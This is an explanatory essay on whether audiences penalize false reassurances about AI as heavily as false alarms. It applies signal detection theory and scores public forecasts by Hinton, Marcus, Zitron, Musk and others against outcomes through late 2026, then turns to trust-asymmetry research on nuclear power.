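# Whether audiences penalize false reassurance about AI as heavily as false alarms

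## What counts as a false alarm, a false reassurance and a loss of credibility

A forecaster raises a false alarm about artificial intelligence by publicly predicting an ability or danger that doesn't arrive in the time given, and offers false reassurance by telling people not to expect one that does arrive. Either mistake may reduce the forecaster's credibility, which means, roughly, how far other people go on believing and heeding what the forecaster says. No published study seems to have measured both losses of credibility for predictions about AI, so any comparison has to rely on fields where researchers have compared the two errors, such as nuclear safety, and on what has happened to particular people who were wrong about AI.

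In *AI Bet!*, the economist Bryan Caplan wagered $500 in January 2023 that no AI would get A's on five of his six latest midterm exams by January 2029. About three months later, OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A on an exam on which ChatGPT had gotten a D, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Elon Musk wrote in November 2014 that the risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI lay within five years, "10 years at most", as Benson (2014) reported in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*. The ten years passed with no AI disaster. Caplan did not concede the bet when GPT-4 got its A, and a risk can be real even if no disaster follows. Still, most readers would count Caplan's bet as an error by a doubter and Musk's warning as an error by someone raising the alarm.

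### Four ways for a prediction to end

Signal detection theory sorts yes-or-no judgments into four outcomes. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) applies this scheme to experts who tell the public whether a hazard is present. The scheme also works for forecasts, as long as someone eventually learns the outcome.

| | The source says it will happen | The source says it will not, or says nothing |
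|---|---|---|
| **It happens** | Hit | Miss |
| **It does not happen in the stated time** | False alarm | All clear |

A false reassurance is a miss that the source stated explicitly. Silence can be a miss too, but nobody keeps a list of what commentators failed to mention, so in practice false reassurances are nearly the only misses that people hold against them. A warning with no deadline, such as "AI will do great harm someday", can never become a false alarm. The claim that "AI will never do this" also has no deadline, so it could prove to be a false reassurance at any time and can never be fully confirmed.

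Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades public forecasts about that year, and they include examples of three of the four outcomes. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had written that AI capable of a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds dead, seemed to be coming in 2025. Taylor marked that "likely false", which makes it a probable false alarm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the language models behind chatbots, had said that no single system would solve more than four of a set list of tasks by the end of the year. Taylor marked that correct, which makes it an all clear. Taylor's own 2023 guess, that the models would probably still fail to solve some word puzzle that is easy for humans, was a false reassurance, and Taylor admitted to having underestimated them. The researcher Matthew Barnett, who bet against Caplan, provides an example of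 a hit. After GPT-4 got an A, Caplan put his own remaining chance of winning at 10 to 15%.

### Discrimination ability and response bias

A source can make many false alarms because it knows little, or because it would rather warn too often than too rarely. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Discrimination ability is how well a source distinguishes dangers that will occur from those that will not. Response bias is the source's tendency, when unsure, to say "danger" or "safe".

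*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows the difference with two people who take a memory test, and their rates can also be applied to forecasters. Suppose each forecaster considers 200 possible dangers, of which 100 will occur and 100 will not. The first two rows below use Wixted's rates, and the third is the mirror image of the second.

| Forecaster | Hits | Misses | False alarms | All clears | Correct |
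|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 84% |
| Quick to warn | 98 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 74% |
| Quick to reassure | 50 | 50 | 2 | 98 | 74% |

The three forecasters are equally good by the theory's measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), although the balanced one looks best. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. This gives about 1 − (−1) = 2 for the balanced forecaster, 2 − 0 = 2 for the one who is quick to warn, and 0 − (−2) = 2 for the one who is quick to reassure. The response bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, which is 0 for the balanced forecaster, about −1 for the one who is quick to warn, and about +1 for the one who is quick to reassure. All three can tell danger from safety equally well and differ only in how much evidence they need before they say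 "danger".

The share of correct calls is also misleading because it depends on how common real dangers are. Suppose only 10 of the 200 dangers are real and the forecasters keep their habits. The one who is quick to reassure is now right about 96% of the time and the one who is quick to warn about 52%, although neither forecaster's skill has changed. Caplan's case for betting against AI relied on such a base rate. Caplan estimated that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. A reader replied under the post that anyone who always says "no" on those grounds will be right 95% of the time but will miss every transformative technology. Such a person leans very strongly toward "no" and has no ability to discriminate between technologies that will be transformative and those that won't.

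Leaning toward one kind of error can be reasonable. It makes sense to warn early if misses are much worse than false alarms, and to hold back if the reverse is true. People also shift their lean after a painful error. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) gives an example from the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet, did not judge it hostile, and lost 37 sailors to its missiles. A year later the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the miss probably made American commanders in the Gulf more prone to a false alarm. That is a guess about two events, but laboratory experiments show that people move their thresholds when the consequences of the two errors change.

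### Whether AI will gain an ability, and whether it will do harm

Caplan and Musk are an uneven comparison, because Caplan was betting on what AI would be able to do and Musk was warning about what it would do to people. People arguing about who was right on AI often conflate these two questions.

The claim that language models cannot reason can reassure listeners only if they believe that the danger depends on reasoning. Marcus makes this claim, or something close to it, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, but he treats the weakness as a source of danger. He lists reasoning and planning among the models' continuing weaknesses and worries that governments have begun to use such unreliable technology in war, where its mistakes could kill people. He also wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare. If a model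 turns out to reason well, Marcus will have been wrong about ability, but it would be odd to accuse him of false reassurance.

The opposite confusion also occurs. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Taylor quotes, said in 2025 that "the real AI" was about five years off and would probably lead to human extinction within a few years of its development. He could be right about when it arrives and wrong about extinction. *The AI people have been right a lot*, by the journalist Dylan Matthews, looks back to 2015, when he was first getting to know a movement that included people worried about AI catastrophe. Readers who agree with the title still have to ask which of those people's claims were right.

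Crossing the two questions gives four positions.

| | Expects serious harm, or wants much more protection against it | Plays the danger down |
|---|---|---|
| **Very capable AI is near** | David Krueger | Jensen Huang, probably |
| **Very capable AI is far off** | Gary Marcus | Andrew Ng, on one reading |

The placements in the right-hand column are uncertain. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, and Fortune (2026) quotes him complaining that critics are "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would improve it. He seems to think that fear of AI does more damage than AI itself, but he doesn't say there that AI poses no danger. Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "decades away or longer", which places him in the bottom row. He belongs in the right-hand column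 only if we assume that AI can't be seriously dangerous before then, which Marcus disputes.

A skeptic is someone who publicly predicts that AI progress will be slow, will stop or will lack some ability. A risk warner is someone who publicly predicts serious harm from AI. The first term concerns AI's progress and the second its harm, so one person can be both. Comparing skeptics with risk warners is therefore a poor experiment. If Caplan loses standing and Musk does not, audiences might punish false reassurance more than false alarms, or errors about ability more than errors about harm, or they might judge Musk differently for reasons unrelated to his predictions. Caplan and Barnett make a better pair because they disagreed about the same exams and deadline, so one of them had to be wrong.

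### Signs that a source has gained or lost credibility

Credibility can't be observed directly, so researchers and commentators rely on indirect evidence. The most familiar kind is the trust rating, which is easy to collect but also easy to misread. In two postal surveys, one about mobile phones and one about building on old industrial land, Eiser and White asked people to rate sources of risk information from 0 (no trust) to 6 (complete trust). Respondents gave high ratings to scientists and doctors and low ratings to business and government. They also rated friends and family highly, even though people in the phone survey thought they knew more about the risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that respondents were instead rating whether they trust their friends in general.

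A ranking of that kind shows the general level of trust. The effect of a failed prediction falls under what Eiser and White call marginal trust, the change in trust that one new piece of information causes. A doctor and a politician may start at very different levels and lose the same amount of trust for the same mistake, or start at the same level and lose different amounts.

Another sign of credibility is whether people act on the advice. Someone who takes an umbrella despite a forecast of a 5% chance of rain shows that they don't trust the forecaster, even if they say otherwise on a survey. For AI commentators, other signs are audience size, invitations to speak, citations by other writers, and influence on policy. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu looks at some of these for Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across, and says people cite him as the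 man who has looked at the numbers. Influence on policy is harder to measure, but people make claims about it. Marcus, for example, complains that people who warn about AI risk have "lots of pull in Washington".

These measures need not move together. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that commentators get podcast and television appearances by taking crisp positions with no room for doubt. If so, a commentator could lose the trust of everyone who checks the record and still be on television more than ever. A credibility penalty is therefore a fall in trust, attention or influence that a source suffers because one of its predictions failed, and any figure for it should be reported with the measure used. The failed prediction has to be the cause, since audiences also shrink when interest in a topic fades.

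### Who is judging

The same error can damage a commentator's credibility with some audiences but not others. The four audiences that matter most for predictions about AI are the general public, the commentator's own followers, specialists, and officials.

The public mostly does not track how often forecasters are right. McClelland points out that without such records, people judge forecasters by a few spectacular failures. Americans judge their intelligence agencies largely on one miss, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one false alarm, Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies get no credit for the many countries they correctly raised no alarm about. The public is unlikely to hear about a wrong forecast of exam grades.

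Followers are more likely to hear of an error and have more reason to forgive it. Eiser and White explain that when people hear bad news about a source they already trust, they may deny that the source made the statement or decide that it meant something else. Luu found both reactions in online arguments about Zitron. Some defenders denied that he had ever said models could not improve further, and others maintained that he was merely early. Luu is a harsh critic of Zitron and read threads rather than surveying anyone, so this evidence shows that such defenders exist but not how many there are. Measuring trust among followers can also mislead, because those who lose faith leave, and the average trust among those who remain can hold steady or rise.

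Specialists can check a claim and may judge the reasoning as well as the result. Luu acknowledges that someone could have Zitron's exact record despite reasoning sensibly, but says that people with good judgment dismiss Zitron because the reasoning is bad too. Specialists might therefore stop trusting a careless forecaster over an error that would only slightly reduce their trust in a careful one.

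Officials have to act on what they hear, so they remember what happened when they did, and their experiences differ. McClelland describes terrorism analysts who learned that missing an attack brings far more blame than raising many false alarms, while colleagues who warn about weapons programs learned the opposite from Iraq. One government office might tolerate someone who overstates a danger, and another might refuse to listen to them.

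### The penalty ratio

The comparison comes down to one number:

penalty ratio = credibility penalty for a miss ÷ credibility penalty for a comparable false alarm

Suppose a source's trust rating falls from 4 to 3 after a miss, and would have fallen from 4 to 3.5 after a false alarm. The penalties are 1 and 0.5, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The two errors are comparable only if they concern the same question, the stakes and the source's confidence were similar, and the audience heard about both. Whether the source admitted the error also matters. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, used three experiments and four surveys to test whether people judge hazard managers on discrimination ability, response bias and openness.

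False reassurance need not damage trust more than a false alarm does. Eiser and White expect patients to lose more trust in a doctor who overlooks a cancer than in one who mistakes a harmless growth for cancer. Courts that presume innocence follow the opposite principle, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Eiser and White say we would have to ask the public to find out whether they would trust a magistrate more after one of these errors than after the other.

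The ratio is also undefined when a false alarm leaves trust unchanged, because the denominator is zero. If a false alarm raises trust, as an openly admitted one did in a nuclear-plant experiment that Eiser and White describe, the ratio becomes negative and meaningless. In both cases, it is better to report the two changes in trust side by side.

The penalty is also measured per error, not in total. The forecaster in the table who is quick to warn makes 2 misses and 50 false alarms. If each miss loses the forecaster five units of credibility and each false alarm loses one, the misses account for 10 units and the false alarms for 50. This forecaster could truthfully blame false alarms for most of the lost credibility, even though the audience penalizes each miss five times as heavily.

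## Scoring the failed predictions of both camps

Before measuring how heavily audiences penalized a failed prediction, a scorer has to establish that it failed, and with AI that often takes some work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who is now prominent in warning about its risks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, would do better than radiologists. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. On one reading the prediction plainly failed, but the verdict depends on choices that a scorer should make openly and in a fixed order.

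### Six steps, applied to the radiologists

Scoring a prediction fairly requires quoting all of it. Marcus opened *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus, with Hinton's forecast and observed that not one radiologist had lost a job to AI. But he quoted only Hinton's five-year estimate. A young doctor writing in The New Republic also quoted Hinton's next words: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." By the ten-year estimate, Marcus judged the forecast more than four years early.

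The next step is to date the claim and identify its deadline and the confidence behind it. Hinton's deadline was 2021, or 2026 with the hedge. His confidence is harder to determine, because "completely obvious" sounds like 95% or more but may apply only to the longer period. A scorer who turns such words into a number should say so. That number is needed to calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event never happens, a 95% forecast scores 0.90 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36.

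The fourth step is to decide what would count as failure, preferably before looking at the results. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do better from his advice to stop training people. Even "do better" could mean reading scans more accurately or doing the whole job. In a forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one reader settled on the demanding test that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, leaving aside any legal requirement for a human doctor. Someone replied that radiologists also perform image-guided surgery, which is much harder to automate.

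The scorer should resolve the claim only then, one version at a time. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, AI models beat humans on benchmarks, the standardized tests of AI performance. But in 2025 American residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a higher 2025 average of $571,000. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, still found strong demand in November 2026, as the ten years ran out. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not direction.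 I would therefore give the narrow claim partial credit and call the broad one, which a medical student would have acted on, a false alarm.

The last step is choosing which claims to score. People remember Hinton's forecast because it went wrong, so it can't show how often he is wrong. Scoring everything in a defined body of work, or a random sample of it, avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions, which its writers grade a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The choice of grader can change a score far more than half credit does. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%.

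Many claims have no deadline. It is fairer to leave these open than to add a deadline afterwards, usually one that makes the speaker look bad. If a verdict is unavoidable, it should be dated and labeled provisional. Other claims cannot fail. To identify them, a scorer can write down the opposite of each claim and ask what the world would look like if the opposite were true. If nobody can answer, or the opposite was never a real possibility, the claim should stay out of the accuracy score but remain on the list, so readers can see what was left out.

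These rules have to apply equally to skeptics and to people who warn about AI risk. Otherwise a scorer might mark a vague warning "not yet" and an equally vague reassurance "wrong", or the reverse, and any later comparison of the penalties would start from a biased list of failed predictions.

### What Marcus meant by a wall

Critics of the skeptics cite the title of Marcus's 2022 essay more than its text, which is more careful. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that diminishing returns were "perhaps" near, but he gave no deadline. Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data. He was firmer about the models of the day, writing that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, could not "reason about the most basic everyday phenomena" and that machines that genuinely understood language were still a long way off.

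Most people who read that title in March 2022 would have expected progress in deep learning to slow down soon. On that reading Marcus was badly wrong, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. On July 19, 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

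Marcus defends himself by saying his claim was narrower. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he says his target was the idea that companies could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) simply by adding data and chips, and he has said much the same in another essay and in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Some industry leaders supported him. The investor Marc Andreessen said in November 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, conceded soon afterwards that scaling laws are not physical laws. AI companies also began to rely on other methods, such as letting a model work on a problem for longer before it answers. Nobody has refuted Marcus if "wall" meant that pretraining alone would not produce AGI, where pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns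 from a vast store of text.

I think the defense works for Marcus's narrow claim, that scaling pretraining alone won't be enough for AGI, but not for the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. The newer methods still use deep neural networks, so if they kept progress going, deep learning did not hit a wall, even if pretraining did. Todd partly disputes the narrow claim too, listing pretraining among four sources of progress that have all kept working so far. But pretraining could keep working and still not be enough for AGI. Settling the question would require someone to scale pretraining and nothing else for many years. The leading companies now combine it with other methods, and probably no one will ever run that experiment.

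### Whether "reasoning" is a mechanism or a performance

The dispute over whether language models can reason is similar. In October 2023 someone on social media assured Marcus that these models could multiply and sent him a paper as proof. Marcus reviewed its results in *Math is hard* (2023). The researchers had trained a model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, whereas a pocket calculator would have scored 100% throughout.

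Marcus concluded that the model was generalizing from similar examples and never finding the procedure for multiplication. "Some kind of hybrid may well work," he wrote, "but LLMs [large language models] on their own remain stuck." This claim is about how the model gets its answers, so a model could solve very hard problems without refuting it, particularly if it can write and run a program to do the arithmetic. Marcus said the sign to look for is accuracy that drops as problems move away from the training examples. A fair test would give a language model longer and longer multiplications, with no calculator or other tools. Theorems about other things don't settle the matter, so I would leave this claim open.

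Still, a reader who wants to know whether AI will soon do a mathematician's work learns little from being told that it lacks a certain internal procedure. Skeptics who defend themselves by saying they meant only the mechanism are not predicting what AI will fail to do, so they can't also claim credit when it fails. Any conclusions they do draw about performance can be wrong.

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Shortly before, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, called the contest result "awfully impressive" and Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Their doubts were reasonable,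 since they knew of only one theorem that an AI system had proved on its own, a result of middling importance from 1996. Contest problems also do not demand the skills that matter most in research, and they cited the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who doubted that success in the contest would carry over. A year later, others had already verified the Jacobian result by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

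Schmidt's year ended in about July 2026, so the Jacobian result arrived very close to the deadline. A strict grader might say that one famous result doesn't make a world-class mathematician and that the flood of results in the autumn came too late. On that view, Schmidt was a few months early and the dismissal was technically correct. But "pure fantasy" expresses near-certainty that nothing of the sort was coming, and such results came within about 15 months at the most generous count. I score the dismissal as a false reassurance about ability. It was odd coming from Marcus, because five months earlier he had explained that the new methods should work in math and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of checked training data. He doubted that the gains would spread to messier real-world problems, and success in mathematics doesn't show that he was wrong about that.

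### Luu's scoring of Zitron

Ed Zitron's forecasts are easier to grade because many of them concern company figures. Luu usually scores futurists by reading whole books and stopping when the author starts repeating points. Zitron repeats himself so much that Luu would have stopped almost immediately, so Luu instead asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking specifically for right or wrong ones. Luu then read or skimmed the linked posts and removed predictions that ChatGPT seemed to have misread or that could not fail.

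The clearest error is Zitron's dismissal of Google's forecast that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of the year. He called the number so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024 he also called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. He predicted that models would keep inventing facts as often as they did in 2024, and argued that this would cap their performance at that year's level. Luu marks both the prediction and the argument as wrong.

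In one disputed case, a Reddit user had listed as a failure Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI raised the money. Luu didn't count this as a success either, because OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned and so was nearly certain to need new funding or go under.

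Such claims can distort a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and gets them all wrong, for an average score of 0.98. Adding 90 near-certainties that come true, also at 99%, would lower the average to about 0.10. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25 and look worse. Luu was right to keep the OpenAI claim out of the accuracy score, but I would still list it, marked "correct but nearly empty", because leaving it out without comment omits a correct prediction by someone Luu dislikes. Risk warners can similarly avoid being marked wrong when they say that AI will cause a disaster unless governments act.

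Luu's results have other limits. ChatGPT's list was neither complete nor random, one person did the grading, and Luu thinks the post almost certainly contains mistakes. After publication, a reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had attached to OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, and Luu corrected it. Luu suggests having several people rate the claims independently. I doubt they would overturn the Gemini or Meta verdicts, because those depend on published figures, but they might well disagree about which claims were too vague to count.

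Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* notes that the errors Luu documents continue until November 2025. After that, most of the predictions Luu found either could not fail or had not come due. Zitron had written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu wonders whether being wrong so often had made him reluctant to give dates. A forecaster who stops giving deadlines also stops making errors that can be scored, so any error rate should be reported with the share of claims that had a deadline.

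### The same rules for alarms

Many forecasts from people with "short timelines", who expect very capable AI within a few years, have failed too. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which Taylor marks "mostly false". In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marks that false in the sense that matters, since the number of lines written is a poor measure of who did the work. These predictions were about ability, so they count as alarms only for listeners who find that ability alarming.

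How far a forecast misses can be as informative as the fact that it missed. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI seems to have solved one about nine months after the deadline. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind was around 2054. A scorer who counts only expired deadlines would record one error for McLau and none for the researchers, although McLau now looks much closer.

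*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over the work of AI research, improves very quickly and becomes dangerous. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event set two years after the start would arrive after 27 to 34 months. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, since it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario described what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. Scoring every date in it as a firm prediction therefore somewhat misrepresents their forecast.

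None of this shows whether the scenario's dangers are real. Max Harms, whom Taylor quotes, understood its writers to predict a strong chance that all humans will be effectively dead within six years, and he agreed with them. That deadline falls in 2031, and Krueger's forecast of extinction has a later one. Brundage's warning about dangerous AI in 2025 probably failed, but it was unusual in having a near deadline. Most catastrophe warnings have a deadline that hasn't arrived, have no deadline, or give a probability well below 100%.

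A quiet year or two is weak evidence against a warning of AI catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 5%, and each assumes the risk stays constant from year to year. The first forecast implies an 81% chance of getting through the first three years safely, and the second implies 98%. Someone who initially found the forecasters equally believable should favor the second by only 55 to 45 after three quiet years, and by about 66 to 34 after ten. The early years count for even less if the first forecaster expects most of the danger to come after AI surpasses humans, as many people who warn about AI risk do.

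An unresolved warning isn't necessarily right, and a skeptic can reasonably complain that predictions of extinction can't be proven wrong for years. But if extinction does happen, nobody will be alive to record that the warning was correct.

### Reassurances that were correct

The most important correct reassurance so far concerns jobs. Todd correctly predicted in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A much bolder prediction, that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within another six months, failed completely.

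Marcus also gets credit for doubting Musk. He cited Musk's forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2025 as misplaced faith in scaling, and wrote in February 2025 that general intelligence seemed increasingly unlikely in the near term. The year ended without it, at least by Taylor's reckoning. The reassurance about jobs, though, has proved right only up to late 2026, and the broader claim that AI will not take many jobs remains open.

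### How whole groups of forecasters did

Panels that answer the same questions give better evidence than individual cases, which can't show which way forecasters err in general. Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026 and includes Todd's own forecasts, some of them made on a panel called LEAP. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

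| What the forecasters were predicting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
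| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Surveyed AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's but still far too low, and Todd had given only a 7% chance of a mathematical breakthrough of this kind by December 2027. One explanation Todd offers is that progress had sped up in 2024 and it wasn't clear whether this would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may instead prove too high.

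An older tournament had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal by July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%, which earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

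The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters were not simply slow to believe in new technology. On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views about threats to human survival. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore a poor reason to adopt their views on extinction or to dismiss the superforecasters' views.

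People worried about AI did fairly well on a third set of questions. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts about 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on one coding benchmark (88% against an actual 81%) and much too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated the public's alarm by proportionally more than they overestimated AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

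Taylor's collection seems to contradict this, since most of the 2025 predictions Taylor evaluated expected too much of AI. Much of the difference comes from how the predictions were sampled. Taylor gathered striking public predictions, and people who expect little to happen next year rarely announce it. Panels ask everyone the same questions, including people who expect nothing dramatic. The questions also differ, since a typical panelist predicts a test score, whereas Musk was predicting an AI smarter than any human. A reader could in good faith conclude that AI is overhyped or underestimated, depending on whether they read only the public announcements or only the panels.

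An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Todd's figures fit that pattern for benchmarks but not for revenue. A single accuracy score for "AI forecasts" would also hide this kind of difference, since a group can underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve while overestimating how fast their effects will follow.

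### Eleven claims side by side

The verdicts below are as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Wrong if it meant that progress would soon slow; open if it meant that pretraining alone won't produce AGI |
| Marcus, 2023: language models on their own never learn the procedure for multiplication | None | Open |
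| Marcus and Davis, 2025: AI-based world-class mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | About July 2026 | False reassurance, though a strict reading of the deadline could save it |
| Zitron: 500 million Gemini users is an absurd forecast | End of the year | False reassurance |
| Zitron: OpenAI will collapse or raise a lot more money | 12 to 24 months | Correct but nearly empty |
| Todd and most forecasters, 2025: no large effect on employment yet | Late 2026 | All clear |
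| Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or 2026 with the hedge | False alarm about the job; partly right about reading images |
| McLau: 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | Wrong; AI seems to have solved one about nine months later |
| Brundage, 2025: AI capable of a very serious incident is coming this year | End of 2025 | Probable false alarm |
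| *AI 2027*: AI automates AI research and becomes dangerous | 2027 and after | Open; events so far at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed |
| Krueger, 2025: human extinction within a few years of "the real AI" | Early to mid 2030s | Open |

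## How a single error changes trust in a source

The best-known research on how mistakes affect trust concerns nuclear power. In the early 1990s Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, and three colleagues asked people to imagine a nuclear plant in their community. Respondents rated how each of 45 news items, considered on its own, would change their trust in the plant's managers (Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*). Bad news, such as poor record keeping, lowered trust more than good news, such as careful record keeping, raised it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) called this "trust asymmetry" and wrote that trust usually forms slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". Eiser and White re-analyzed the ratings and found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item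 lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good one raised it by 3.07.

Slovic compared how bad news and good news affect trust. A miss and a false alarm are both bad news, so both should reduce trust, but Slovic's result doesn't show which reduces it more. The bad items in the study include drunk employees, falsified records and a cover-up, but none of the 45 items describes a false alarm.

The asymmetry suggests that a forecaster can't easily make up for one conspicuous failure with one success. Among items describing a single event rather than a standing policy, bad ones moved trust by 5.10 points and good ones by 2.50. Slovic's explanation is that bad events tend to be specific and easy to identify, whereas it is hard to say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. A year without a disaster isn't news, so skeptics who correctly predict that AI will cause no disaster this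 year have the same problem.

Even the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Eiser and White described 12 events, half good and half bad, as happening in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people were more inclined to trust a message that a food coloring was harmful than one that it was safe. White and other colleagues later found that negative messages had the advantage only among people who already disliked such additives, and that for vitamins the positive messages tended to have more effect. A listener who already fears AI may therefore trust someone who warns of its risks more than someone who doubts them, even before either has been right or wrong.

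### Eight events at a nuclear plant

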